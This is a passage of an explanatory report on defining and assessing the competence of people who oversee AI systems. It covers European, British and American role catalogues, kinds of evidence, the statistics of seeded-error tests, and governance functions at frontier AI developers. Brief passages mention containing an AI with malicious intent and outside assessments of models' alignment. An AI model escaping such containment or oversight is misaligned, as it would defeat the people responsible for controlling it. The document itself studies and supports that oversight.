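The fullest European catalogue of AI professional roles is CWA 18398, which CEN published on 24 June 2026. A CWA, or CEN Workshop Agreement, is a text that interested parties negotiate, and CEN states that it is not an official standard. The details below come from the February draft, which was open for public comment until 5 April, according to CEN's *Draft CWA for comment* (2026), so the wording of individual profiles may have changed since.

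The draft contains 37 role profiles, from data scientist to auditor, all on one template. Each profile gives:

- a title, related titles, a one-sentence summary and a mission
- deliverables, divided by whether the person is accountable for them, responsible for them or a contributor
- the main tasks
- the necessary competences, with a level from the European e-Competence Framework, which runs from e-1 to e-5
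- personal skills, and an area in which to measure performance

The AI safety specialist analyses systems for possible harms, designs protective measures, monitors behaviour and assists with incidents. The first deliverable the specialist is accountable for is "safety of stakeholders", and the suggested measure of performance is "effective safety measures in place". Neither would work as a criterion. The draft uses an identical sentence on risk management for the safety specialist, the responsible AI officer, the compliance officer, the human-AI interaction lead and the auditor, so that sentence cannot be used to distinguish a good safety specialist from a good auditor.

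The human-AI interaction lead is the role closest to keeper of a competence map. This person records everyone who oversees an AI system, with their role, responsibility and confirmed qualifications. The lead also logs interventions, documents thresholds for how effective each person's oversight is, and represents the overseers' interests to top management. Few organisations give anyone this last task, though it could matter a good deal if overseers have too many cases to check properly.

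In the governance profiles, the compliance officer develops and enforces internal AI policies and also regularly audits AI systems. This is a problem under SFIA's rule because the officer could end up auditing controls that he or she designed. The lender avoids this by assigning the policies to its safety officers and the checks to its compliance officer.

The auditor's tasks include testing systems for bias, accuracy and robustness, but the profile requires testing competence only at e-2, the level for running predefined tests. The safety specialist is at e-3 and tests independently. An organisation that copied the auditor's profile might hire an auditor who has to rely on tests that the system's builders designed.

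The catalogue's largest omission is professional users, people who apply AI within another field. The omission is deliberate, because CEN distinguishes them from the AI professionals the catalogue covers. CEN's examples of professional users include a financial analyst who interprets AI-generated risk scores. Marsh's job is very nearly the same, so the twenty people with the most direct influence on the lender's credit decisions have no profile. CEN also classes a programmer who uses an AI tool to write ordinary software as only a user. The responsible AI officer does have a profile, and a separate European standard, EN 18274, deals with AI ethicists.

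#### SFIA's levels of responsibility

SFIA 9, the current version of SFIA's framework, includes a scale of responsibility, which CEN's profiles lack. Its seven levels range from following instructions under close supervision to setting an organisation's strategy. SFIA's *Illustrative levelled role archetypes for CWA 18398 AI Professional Role Profiles* applies these levels to the published CEN catalogue. At level 3, an AI safety specialist carries out safety checks within a defined area. At level 4, the specialist conducts assessments and designs controls, and at level 6, the specialist sets the approach for whole parts of the organisation.

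This would help the lender write a job advertisement, because "AI safety officer" could describe any of those roles. The lender's safety officers reject releases without asking a superior, which probably puts them at about level 5. SFIA warns that its levels are not directly equivalent to those of the e-Competence Framework, so "level 3" is unclear unless the advertisement names the framework.

The levels measure autonomy and accountability, but a person with plenty of both can still miss faults in release files. The mapping also leaves out professional users because CEN does.

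#### Two British frameworks

The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, developed the *AI Skills for Business Competency Framework* (2026), whose version 3 appeared on 9 March. Innovate UK's *AI Skills for Business Competency Framework & Resources* explains that personas describe how people interact with AI, duties set out the resulting tasks, and competencies set out the capabilities those tasks require. The framework breaks each competency into statements of knowledge, skill and behaviour, places it in a phase of an AI project, and assigns a proficiency level.

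Innovate UK's framework derives competencies from duties, much as HSE's method does, and would suit an employer that wants to plan training for a mixed workforce. But it takes its duties from general personas, whereas the lender takes them from its own list of harms. None of the components Innovate UK lists covers a person's authority to stop a system or which duties must be held by different people.

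Skills England, the government's skills agency, offers a simpler framework. *AI skills tools package* (Ameen, 2025) sorts AI skills into technical, responsible and non-technical groups at entry, middle and managerial level, based on six national workshops and an expert roundtable. For instance, an entry-level worker should be able to identify bias in outputs, and a manager should define who is accountable for AI use in a team. The framework centres on generative AI, so it fits the lender's customer-service agent better than its scoring system. Ameen notes that it does not address particular occupations or sectors, and that later versions may add regulatory competencies and AI procurement.

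The accompanying *Annex B* (2025) illustrates the consequence for safety work with the example of Thomas, head of digital strategy at a retail bank, who is introducing AI into fraud detection. The framework leads him to three skills: managing the integration of AI into services, managing data protection and ethics, and planning AI strategy. He could have all three and still be unable to tell that the fraud model had begun to miss a new kind of fraud. In a more convincing case from the same annex, the owner of a small clinic uses the framework to find gaps in her team's basic skills and to recognise when she needs outside help.

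Skills England also published *AI foundation skills for work* (2026), a benchmark of basic skills for staff who use only simple tools. Training companies use the benchmark to design courses, and it could supply content for Interface's lower tiers.

#### The American cybersecurity framework

The NICE framework, which NIST maintains, describes cybersecurity work in the United States and includes a competency area called AI Security. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, gives the version 2.0.0 definition, which covers protecting AI from cyberattacks, keeping it adequately contained, and countering the threat when the AI or its users have malicious intent. NIST updated the area in version 2.1.0, and NIST's *NICE Framework Components v2.2.0* (2026) followed in April. When NIST proposed the competency area, it said it also planned to work with the cybersecurity community on adding AI-related tasks,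 knowledge and skills to the framework's work roles.

Containment is useful to include because the British and European catalogues pay more attention to the quality of an AI system's output than to what the system can access. The lender could use it to write a criterion for limiting the agent's access to customer accounts. But the framework is about security, and most of the harms on the lender's list can happen without an attacker. For example, an agent that misreads "the first Monday in May" will move the payment to the wrong date.

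| Catalogue | Version described here | How it sorts the work | Safety work it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| CEN's CWA 18398 | February 2026 draft; final text published June 2026 | 37 role profiles | Overseers and operators who are not AI specialists |
| SFIA 9 mapping | Mapping of the published CWA 18398 | Seven levels of responsibility | The same groups as CEN; skill at catching a particular system's errors |
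| Turing Institute | Version 3, March 2026 | Personas, duties and competencies | Authority to stop a system; separation of duties |
| Skills England | November 2025 | Three skill groups at three job levels | Sector-specific work, regulatory competencies and procurement |
| NICE | AI Security definition from version 2.0.0; version 2.2.0 followed in April 2026 | Cybersecurity work roles and competency areas | Harm that involves no attack or malicious intent |

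### Using a catalogue to check the lender's list

The lender uses all three starting points for different purposes. It derives the seven roles from its hazard list, uses Interface's L0 and L1 to organise general training for the whole company, and finally compares its twelve activities with the 37 profiles in the CEN catalogue.

Most of the profiles concern work that the lender does not do, such as AI research, but the profile for the AI incident response and reporting lead reveals a gap in the lender's roles. In SFIA's mapping, this lead coordinates the investigation of an incident, the corrective action and the reports to stakeholders or regulators. The lender has people who can stop the agent and suspend the scoring system, but it has given nobody the job of finding out what went wrong and telling the vendor and the affected customers.

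The lender adds this as a thirteenth activity and assigns it to the AI safety officers, who already know the systems and the release files. That creates a new conflict of interest, because the officer who approved a faulty change might investigate her own decision. The lender therefore adds a condition to the role that the safety officer who did not approve the change must carry out the investigation.

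## What counts as evidence of competence, and how much is enough

Once the lender has criteria, an assessor needs evidence that each person meets them. A service clerk who must be able to stop the customer-service agent at night might offer a course certificate, a statement that she feels confident, or the log of a drill in which she stopped the agent within six minutes. An assessor could enter the same tick in the matrix for any of these, although only the drill log shows that she has stopped the agent.

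Medical schools have a well-known way of sorting such evidence. In 1990 the American educator George Miller distinguished four levels at which a school can assess a doctor. Applied to the clerk, they are:

- **Knows:** she can say where the stop control is.
- **Knows how:** she can explain when to use it and what will happen to customers in mid-conversation.
- **Shows how:** she stops the agent in a drill.
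- **Does:** she stops it during a real fault on a night shift.

The table below ranks seven kinds of evidence, from weakest to strongest, for an activity that someone performs every day.

| Evidence | Miller's level | What it can show at best | How it commonly misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attendance record | None | The person was present | Being present is not learning |
| Self-rating | None | How confident the person feels | Confidence is a poor guide to ability |
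| Qualification or certificate | Knows, sometimes knows how | The person once met a common standard | The standard omits the organisation's own systems |
| Written exam on the system | Knows, knows how | The person understands how this system fails | An AI tool may have supplied the answers |
| Work portfolio | Does, indirectly | The person has produced good work | The person chose the best pieces and may have had help |
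| Observed task or simulation | Shows how | The person can do the work in set conditions | There are few cases, and people try harder when watched |
| Record of live performance | Does | The person does the work in practice | Rare events are missing, and the right answer may be unknown |

The order changes for rare activities, where a drill is much better evidence than a live record. A clerk with two years of quiet night shifts has a long live record but has never stopped the agent. Live records are also weaker evidence for credit decisions than they look. If J. Marsh wrongly upholds a refusal, the applicant gets no loan, so nobody finds out that he would have repaid it.

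### Self-rating

Asking people whether they are competent takes little effort, and many organisations do little more. *Do People Have Insight Into Their Abilities?* (Zell and Krizan, 2014) combined 22 meta-analyses that compared people's ratings of their own abilities with test scores, grades or supervisors' judgements. The data covered more than 330,000 people, according to Iowa State University (2014). The average correlation was 0.29, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Self-ratings therefore accounted for about 8 percent of the variation in performance (0.29 squared).

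The correlation between self-ratings and performance was 0.26 for vocational skills and 0.22 for medical skills. People judged themselves somewhat better on specific abilities (0.28) than on general ones (0.18), and better on simple tasks (0.32) than on complex ones (0.20). The correlation was highest, at 0.63, for competence in a language, where learners constantly find out whether others understand them. Credit overseers get much less feedback, so there is little reason to expect them to judge themselves that well. These correlations show that the people with the highest self-ratings are often not the best performers, but they don't show whether people tend to overrate or underrate themselves.

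The relationship between self-rated and tested competence may be weaker still for AI. *Beyond AI Literacy* (Verí, 2026) pooled three studies in which the same people rated their AI literacy and took a test of it. The correlation was 0.055, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.047 to 0.156, so the data are compatible with no relationship. The evidence is thin, however. All three studies came from one research programme, used related questionnaires and tested knowledge rather than performance at work. The largest study, which carries 77 percent of the weight, reports a correlation and a significance value that are inconsistent with each other.

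*How to Assess AI Literacy* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern outside that programme. The researchers gave 288 Taiwanese teachers and trainee teachers a questionnaire and a multiple-choice test built on classroom scenarios. The twelve correlations between parts of the questionnaire and parts of the test ranged from 0.07 to 0.24. One group of 43 rated themselves highly but scored lower on the test, while another group of 59 rated themselves low but scored near the average.

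The study does not settle whether AI training makes people overconfident. When teachers with and without earlier AI training were analysed separately, overestimation appeared only among the trained teachers. The discussion section nevertheless attributes more balanced self-assessment to earlier training. The study also did not control for why teachers chose or received training, so neither interpretation would show what the training caused.

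Self-ratings still have a use. If eight of the lender's 14 service staff say they would hesitate to stop the agent, the lender has learned something about its training or management, but it should not conclude that the other six could stop the agent.

### Written tests of AI knowledge

A test with right answers is an improvement, but until recently there were few. Lintner's 2024 review, which Interface cites, identified 16 AI literacy scales. Verí reports that 13 asked people to rate themselves and only three tested performance. None of the validation work had examined measurement error, so an employer could not tell whether a difference of a few points between two people reflected a real difference in AI literacy.

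Researchers have since published better tests. One has 12 questions and norms from 2,131 German-speaking adults, whose median score was 8. Another has 20 questions on generative AI, and its scores predicted people's performance on tasks with a generative AI tool better than their self-ratings did. Either test could help an employer check the general AI literacy of staff in Interface's two lower tiers, but neither has a pass mark validated for workplace use.

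Neither would help much with the lender's agent operators. Verí looked for a validated test of whether a person can supervise an AI agent that takes actions, and found none that covered the whole job. Such a test would have to cover choosing the narrowest permissions for a task, noticing when a plan no longer fits the facts, returning to a known good state, and independently checking that the agent did what it reported. Verí's search was targeted rather than exhaustive, but for now an employer probably has to write its own test.

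People can also do well on written tests by repeating the expected words, as operators at the Longford gas plant did with an answer from their training manual. This is harder when the assessor asks for the reason behind an answer and then changes one fact in the scenario.

### What language models' exam results mean

Professional certificates in AI governance usually depend on a multiple-choice exam. In *Can We Trust AI to Govern AI?*, Witherspoon, Aye and Hao (2025) gave ten language models four sample exams from the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP), a trade association. One was for its Artificial Intelligence Governance Professional (AIGP) certificate, and the other three covered privacy management (CIPM), American privacy law (CIPP/US) and privacy technology (CIPT). The models worked without reference materials or other tools.

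The IAPP requires 300 out of 500 points to pass and keeps its weighting secret. Witherspoon and colleagues estimate that a candidate must answer between 66 and 83 percent of questions correctly to pass, depending on which ones they get right. The researchers treat about 83 or 84 percent correct as a definite pass.

| Exam | Definite pass | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 | Llama 3 8B (lowest scorer) | Models at or above a definite pass |
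|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIGP | 83.3% | 93.9% | 91.9% | 72.7% | 9 of 10 |
| CIPM | 84.4% | 92.2% | 90.0% | 57.8% | 8 of 10 |
| CIPP/US | 83.3% | 90.0% | 93.3% | 63.3% | 7 of 10 |
| CIPT | 83.3% | 92.2% | 90.0% | 66.7% | 8 of 10 |

These were sample exams rather than the live ones, and the models may have met similar questions in training. But developers have since released much stronger models, so anyone who can use a chatbot during an exam like this should expect to pass it.

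Despite these results, the exams still provide some evidence of a person's competence, because someone who passes without help has usually spent weeks on the subject and may have learned a good deal that the exam did not cover. The same cannot be assumed of a language model, or of a candidate who copies from one. Witherspoon and colleagues note that the exams do not test all the work and judgement that the profession requires.

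### Cheating with AI

Some professionals have already used AI to cheat on tests of competence. In July 2025 a partner at KPMG Australia took an internal course on AI and uploaded the training manual to an AI tool to answer a test question. The firm's detection software flagged it in August, according to Accounting Times' *KPMG partner uses AI to cheat on AI test, faces fine* (2026), which reports 28 cases of staff using AI to cheat in internal exams since that July. The partner, a registered company auditor, had to retake the test and was fined A$10,000, according to The Irish Times' *KPMG partner in Australia fined over using AI to pass AI test* (2026). Late in 2025 the Association of Chartered Certified Accountants, the world's largest accounting body, abandoned remote exams because its safeguards could not keep up with cheating.

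Moving the exam into a hall does not fully prevent cheating with AI. *South Korea faces an AI cheating scandal* (Ganglani, 2026) reports that the top scorer in South Korea's national tax accountant exam confessed in a November 2026 video to photographing the questions with a small hidden camera, sending them to an AI tool and reading the answers on his phone. He had answered 159 of the 160 first-stage questions correctly, according to *Top tax accountant exam scorer admits to cheating using AI* (Jung, 2026). The government then opened an investigation into 528 categories of national qualification, according to *South Korea widens AI exam cheating probe as fairness concerns grow nationwide* (Korea Pro, 2026).

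These cases show that such cheating works, even for someone who knows little of the subject. They do not show how common it is, because they came to light through detection software and a confession. An online quiz that staff take alone is still a reasonable way to learn, and perhaps enough for general awareness, but it should not count as evidence of competence in a safety-related activity. For that, someone has to watch the candidate and control the devices in the room, or ask follow-up questions in person.

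Banning AI can also make a test less realistic. If Marsh normally uses an AI tool that summarises application files, testing her without it would assess her on a job she doesn't do. The lender could let her use the tool and include files that it summarises wrongly. The result would then apply to Marsh working with that tool, and the lender should note this in the record.

### Certificates, for and against

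Interface recommends that the EU not introduce a certificate for AI literacy yet. It argues that researchers should first develop valid ways to measure what people learn and whether they can use it in another job. A certificate introduced before then could become a box-ticking exercise and create a market for untested courses.

There is also a reasonable case for external exams. An outside examiner has no interest in passing someone because the night shift is short of staff. A nine-person credit broker cannot write a good exam, and a new employer is unlikely to give much weight to an applicant's internal test record from an old one. In 2025 the IAPP's three privacy exams were also accredited under ISO 17024, a standard for bodies that certify people, which gives some assurance about how the exams are run. Witherspoon and colleagues do not list the AI governance exam among the accredited ones.

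The duty to assign competent overseers to credit scoring starts in December 2027, and researchers may not have validated tests for such work by then. Until they do, employers will have to rely on other evidence, and a supervised exam is better evidence than attendance at training.

The main objection to a certificate is that employers treat it as evidence of more than it covers. *Competence Assessment and Major Accident Prevention* (Wright, Berman and Turner, 2003), a summary of research for HSE, points out that vocational qualifications based on everyday work may leave out emergencies and other infrequent tasks, and can include much that has no bearing on major accidents. Some companies told the researchers that their assessments had come to follow the qualification's syllabus instead of their own activities.

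The US Department of Defense treats certificates as only the first half of a qualification. Its 2023 manual for qualifying cyber staff, DoD Manual 8140.03, has a matrix for each work role that lists acceptable degrees, courses and certifications at basic, intermediate and advanced level. Any one of these can give a person the foundational qualification. The person must then show on the job that they can do the work in that setting. The department's wider catalogue of work roles includes several for AI, such as a specialist in testing and evaluation.

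The lender could copy this for its AI safety officers. They would have to pass both a governance certificate, covering the law and general vocabulary, and the test with release files, covering the work itself.

### Which assessments predict performance at work

Research on hiring can be used to check Miller's levels, because employers have compared many kinds of assessment with later job performance. *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports each method's average correlation with overall job performance, and a lower value that the correlation should exceed in about nine in ten settings.

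| Selection method | Average correlation with job performance | Value that about 90% of settings should exceed |
|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.42 | 0.18 |
| Job knowledge test | 0.40 | 0.23 |
| Work sample | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.19 | −0.01 |
| Years of job experience | 0.07 | −0.07 |

Some of these figures are much lower than the ones psychologists used to quote. An influential summary from 1998 put work samples at 0.54. Sackett and colleagues argue that earlier researchers overcorrected for the fact that employers only see the performance of people they hired. Those researchers took a correction suited to studies of applicants and applied it to studies of existing staff, which make up about 80 percent of the evidence.

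Tests of knowledge do better here than work samples, in which people do a piece of the job, although Miller's levels suggest the opposite. The gap is small compared with the variation between settings. The figures also come from hiring, where an employer wants to predict general performance over several years, whereas Marsh's assessor wants to know whether she catches wrong credit recommendations now. A sample of those recommendations is direct evidence of that, but the figures are a good reason to test knowledge as well.

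In a structured interview, the assessor asks every candidate the same planned questions and scores the answers on a common scale, which probably explains much of the method's advantage over ordinary interviews. Structured interviews suit activities that an assessor cannot count, such as the accountable executive's decisions about risk.

The very low figure for years of experience supports the concern that clause 7.2 of ISO/IEC 42001 lets organisations treat long service as competence. The most effective methods are generally specific to the job, which supports the lender's decision to base its criteria on activities.

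### How high-hazard industries watch people work

Wright and colleagues found that many operators of hazardous sites had matrices of jobs and competences, but few had developed a set of methods for assessing whether people had those competences. The most common method was observation by a supervisor or trainer. In the best cases, the observer had a description of the correct way to do the task, a list of questions and a minimum number of correct performances. In the worst cases, colleagues simply vouched for each other, which the researchers considered poor practice.

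Their examples of good criteria translate well to AI:

- An operator with emergency duties carries out the response successfully in three different accident scenarios, taken from the site's own safety case.
- A safety engineer reads a plant diagram into which the assessor has put defects, finds all of them and specifies the changes needed.
- A supervisor manages the removal of a pump from the first plan to the checks before restart.

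The plant diagram is a seeded-error test, like the one Marsh took. The three scenarios would improve the lender's drill for agent operators, which so far has only one alarm, so a clerk could learn it by heart. The lender therefore adds a second scenario, in which the agent promises customers reductions it has no authority to give, and a third, in which the usual stop control does not respond.

The method should also fit the kind of competence. For a fixed procedure, the assessor can simply ask the person to demonstrate it. Judgement is harder to observe, so the assessor may ask the person to think aloud while reading a screen. If talking would interfere with the thinking, as it can with some kinds, it is better to ask afterwards. Wright and colleagues recommend asking questions even after a correct performance, because the person may have been lucky.

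The industries rely on simulation to assess competence in rare emergencies. Assessors test airline pilots, submarine commanders and managers of offshore installations with exercises based on accident scenarios from risk assessments. Observers follow a checklist of behaviours, such as how the person gathers information, delegates and decides under stress. An AI drill costs much less than a flight simulator because the lender can run a copy of its agent on invented accounts.

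An assessor also needs to see how a person reached a result. As Verí notes, an answer can be correct even if the person skipped a check or exceeded their permissions to reach it. In the drill, the log of commands and account access would show whether a clerk had stopped the agent by borrowing a colleague's password.

### How many errors a test needs

A seeded-error test produces a number, which makes it easy to trust too much. Suppose a test contains 20 errors and the pass mark is 16. If a reviewer catches each error with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of passing a test with *n* errors and a pass mark of *m* is

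P(pass) = Σ C(n, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed from k = m to k = n

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k errors out of n. A spreadsheet can do the calculation with its binomial function. For 20 errors and a pass mark of 16, someone who truly catches 60 percent of errors passes about 5 percent of the time. At 80 percent the chance is about 63 percent, and at 90 percent it is about 96 percent.

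This test works well for separating very weak reviewers from very good ones, but a reviewer who catches 70 percent of errors still has a 24 percent chance of passing. Whether that is acceptable depends on what happens to the errors they miss.

A reviewer who catches all 20 errors in a test could still have a true miss rate of about 14 percent. This is the 95 percent upper bound, 1 − 0.05^(1/n), where n is the number of errors in the test, and 3/n gives nearly the same answer. For a perfect score to show a miss rate below 10 percent at this confidence level, the test must contain at least 29 errors. Showing a rate below 5 percent takes at least 59.

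To choose the test's length and pass mark, the lender decides which catch rate is too low to accept and how often it could tolerate passing someone at that rate. It also decides which rate is good and how often it could tolerate failing someone who achieves it. Suppose it wants someone with a 70 percent catch rate to pass no more than 5 percent of the time, and someone with a 90 percent catch rate to pass at least 90 percent of the time.

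| Test | True rate 60% | True rate 70% | True rate 80% | True rate 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 errors, pass mark 16 | 5% | 24% | 63% | 96% |
| 20 errors, pass mark 18 | 0.4% | 4% | 21% | 68% |
| 40 errors, pass mark 32 | 0.6% | 11% | 59% | 98% |
| 40 errors, pass mark 34 | 0.1% | 2% | 29% | 90% |

Raising the pass mark to 18 keeps out the weaker reviewer but also fails almost a third of the good ones. Only the test with 40 errors and a pass mark of 34 meets both conditions. But if one file in five contains an error, as in Marsh's test, each reviewer has to work through 200 files, for a total of 4,000 across all twenty reviewers.

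#### Marsh's result again

Marsh's own test had only eight errors, and she found seven. Someone who catches 60 percent of errors would reach the pass mark of seven about 11 percent of the time, and someone who catches 80 percent would reach it about half the time. The 95 percent lower bound on Marsh's true catch rate is 53 percent.

Many good reviewers would also fail the test. A reviewer who catches 90 percent of errors has an 81 percent chance of catching at least seven of the eight. If she also wrongly overrides 5 percent of sound recommendations, she has a 79 percent chance of staying within the limit of two wrong overrides. If the two results are independent, her chance of doing both is about 64 percent, so more than a third of such reviewers would fail.

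The lender's test for safety officers has the same problem. It contains three faulty release files, and an officer who catches 60 percent of faults would find all three 22 percent of the time. The files take so long to read that a test with 20 faults is hardly practical. The lender could instead add a few seeded files every quarter and have the second officer countersign approvals until there have been enough seeded files.

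#### Errors of different kinds

The formula treats all errors as equally hard to find, which they rarely are. Suppose four of the 20 errors occurred because the data feed recorded a missing income as zero. A reviewer who does not know about this fault could miss all four, catch the other 16 and pass. She would then approve wrong refusals whenever the fault recurred.

The remedy is a rule that strength in one area cannot offset weakness in another. Verí calls such rules non-compensatory and proposes them for workplace assessment, though none of the studies in the review tested whether they work better than a total score. The lender could require a reviewer to find at least three of the four missing-income errors as well as 16 of the 20 overall. Each extra condition makes a good reviewer more likely to fail by bad luck, so it makes sense to reserve them for faults that would do real damage.

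### Matching evidence to the harm

HSE's principle is that rigour should rise with the possible harm, but it doesn't specify how much evidence is enough. The lender turns the principle into a rule with four levels. The boundaries between the levels are a matter of judgement, since nobody has tested where they should lie.

| If the person makes a mistake | Least evidence the lender accepts | Example | Who assesses |
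|---|---|---|---|
| The harm is small and easy to reverse | Attendance and a short quiz | Drafting an internal note with a chatbot | Nobody; software marks the quiz |
| One customer suffers, and will probably notice | Observation on several real cases | Correcting a wrong payment date | A trained team leader |
| One customer suffers seriously, and may never find out | Seeded-error test with at least 20 errors, then a second reviewer's check of live decisions | Overriding a credit recommendation | Someone outside the person's team |
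| Many customers suffer before anyone else can step in | Success in three different scenarios, followed by questions | Stopping the agent at night | Two assessors, one from another department |

The third level is stricter than the test Marsh took. The lender accepts her result because a second reviewer can check a sample of her decisions until she takes a longer test. That test is planned to have 20 errors among 100 files and a pass mark of 16. The lender accepts that a reviewer who finds 70 percent of errors might pass, and the check of live decisions is partly meant to catch such a reviewer.

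#### Who may assess

An assessor needs to know the work well enough to ask searching questions and recognise a wrong answer. Wright and colleagues add that assessors should be competent at assessment itself and credible to the people they assess. A short in-house course may be enough to prepare an assessor to observe a simple task. Judging how someone communicates or decides under pressure takes more training, because the assessor must learn which behaviours to look for.

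An assessor's independence matters most when failing someone would be inconvenient for the assessor. A service manager with two vacancies on the night rota has a reason to judge a hesitant performance in a drill good enough. Anyone at the lender who knows enough to assess the safety officers also depends on their approvals, so the lender pays an outside specialist to do it.

Two assessors should reach similar results for the same performance. The lender can check this by having P. Iyer and a colleague separately mark ten tests in which reviewers had to support their overrides from the file. If the two assessors often disagree, the criterion is too vague or one of them needs training. The lender should also compare test results with the reviewers' later work. When people who passed go on to perform badly, Wright and colleagues recommend reviewing the assessment as well as the people.

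#### What the record must contain

Marsh's row already names the activity, the criterion, the context, the result, the assessor and the expiry date. For the evidence to be worth much to someone who was not in the room, the record also needs:

- the set of cases used, so that nobody takes the same one twice
- the number of errors of each kind, and how many the person found
- the conditions, including the time allowed, who supervised, and which AI tools the person could use
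- the assessor's reasons, where the result depended on judgement
- every attempt, including the failures

Retaking a test raises the chance of a pass even if the reviewer hasn't improved. A reviewer who catches 70 percent of errors has a 24 percent chance of passing the 20-error test in one attempt, and a 56 percent chance of passing at least once in three. If she has had more training between attempts, her third result may reflect a real improvement. The lender can judge whether she improved only if the record includes the first two scores and what she did after each. Organisations are likely to leave out the failed attempts because a pass seems to be enough evidence.

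## Executives, safety officers and compliance staff

Only four of the 86 people in the lender's matrix are in this group: the accountable executive, two AI safety officers and the compliance officer. But they decide whether everyone else's work is good enough, so a weakness in one of them can undo safeguards that the others provide. They are also hard to assess, because they make few decisions and the colleagues who know their work best often depend on them.

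### The four functions in Measure 8.1

Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, divide the work of managing serious AI risks into four functions. The code's safety chapter is for companies that develop the most capable general-purpose models, which can sign it to help show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Measure 8.1 describes an arrangement that the EU will presume to be sufficient:

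| Function | What it involves | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Overseeing how the company assesses and reduces risk | A committee of the supervisory board, or another independent body |
| Ownership | Managing the risks and the response to serious incidents | Executives who run the activities that create the risk, such as the head of research |
| Support and monitoring | Helping and checking the owners, and conducting risk assessments | At least one executive who does not run those activities |
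| Assurance | Telling the board whether the arrangements are adequate | A head of internal audit or similar, with outside auditors where appropriate |

Ownership goes to the executives with the most to gain from a release, presumably because they can change the product, its budget and its launch date, which a risk manager in another department cannot do. The monitoring executive is there to counter their bias, and so must not share their commercial duties. Under Measure 8.2, everyone with one of these responsibilities also needs suitable staff, money, information and computing power.

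In a smaller company, a single board member can hold the oversight function, and the board itself can provide assurance by periodically assessing the arrangements. The company still needs someone at executive level to do the monitoring.

The code does not bind the lender, but the lender can easily adopt its division of responsibilities. The lender's accountable executive is its head of lending, who owns the risk because she sets the score cut-off. The safety officers monitor the risk, the compliance officer provides assurance, and the board's risk committee oversees all of them. Compared with the code, this arrangement is weaker in one respect, because neither safety officer is an executive. The lender gives them direct access to the chair of the risk committee, but this is second best because they see the chair once a quarter, while the head of lending attends every management meeting.

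Measure 8.1 sets out who should be responsible for what but includes little about the abilities those people need. It calls for "suitable" executives as risk owners without listing anything they must know or be able to do.

### How the frontier developers fill these functions

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology, compared eight AI companies with the code in November 2025. It found that five had published safety frameworks and that DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud had not. Meta's and xAI's frameworks did not mention an audit function. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since published new versions of their frameworks, and OpenAI has added a second framework.

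The table below groups the current arrangements at three companies under the code's headings. The companies do not use these headings, so the fit is approximate.

| Function | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Board of directors and Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body of trustees | Board of OpenAI Ireland, for EU purposes | AGI Futures Council, which includes members of Alphabet's board |
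| Ownership | Chief executive, jointly with the Responsible Scaling Officer | OpenAI's leadership | Launch Review forum, which approves model releases |
| Support and monitoring | Responsible Scaling Officer | Safety Advisory Group | AGI Safety Council, under version 2.0 of the framework |
| Assurance | Roughly annual outside review of procedure | Assessors from four outside organisations | Little external accountability, according to one review |

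#### Anthropic

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives a single official, the Responsible Scaling Officer, unusually wide duties. The officer approves decisions to develop or deploy models, reviews major contracts, interprets the policy, ensures it has enough resources and receives reports of non-compliance. The officer and the chief executive together make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate. The board and the trust receive that decision afterwards and have to approve it only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other developers' models already pose similar risks. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on 2 December.

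This officer has power that many safety staff lack. But the same person helps make the decision and oversees whether the company follows the policy, so the ownership and monitoring functions overlap. Nothing in the policy's governance section bars the officer from running research or product work, which the code's model arrangement would forbid for a monitor. Outside checks therefore matter more, but the annual review examines whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, not whether the outcome was right, so a poor judgement about risk could pass if the procedures were followed.

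Anthropic's leadership has recently shown that it will halt model releases for safety reasons. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep pace. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the pause in an essay on 30 November 2026.

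#### OpenAI

OpenAI's leadership decides on safeguards after experts advise it. Under the company's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, the Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders from different departments, recommends which safeguards a model needs. The leadership can reject these recommendations, and a board committee can reverse the leadership's decision, according to the Future of Life Institute's summary. If OpenAI had a competence map, stopping a release would belong in the leadership's rows, and the leadership would have to show that it can judge the group's advice.

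OpenAI's May 2026 *Frontier Governance Framework* makes the board of OpenAI Ireland responsible for oversight in the EU. It also lists the officials who may propose changes to the framework, including the head of preparedness, the chief information security officer and the general counsel.

These arrangements may not last long. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI was revising its Preparedness Framework after its Astra model came close to a critical threshold for hacking ability. In the same week, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, at the end of July. OpenAI denied this. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the newspaper and OpenAI agree that senior staff now lead the work on separate subjects, such as biological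 and cyber risk. OpenAI says they all report to its head of safety.

Dividing the work by subject could well improve the expertise behind each assessment. It also means that someone has to judge the combined risk of a model that is moderately worrying in several areas, a task that is easy to overlook. According to OpenAI's account, this would probably fall to the head of safety. An organisation that reorganises in this way should check that its map still assigns the judgement of combined risk to a person, and that an assessor has considered whether that person can make it.

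In November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would do assurance work inside the company, evaluating its safeguards, its monitoring and its models' alignment. The protocols for these assessments cover conflicts of interest and include cooling-off periods.

#### Google DeepMind

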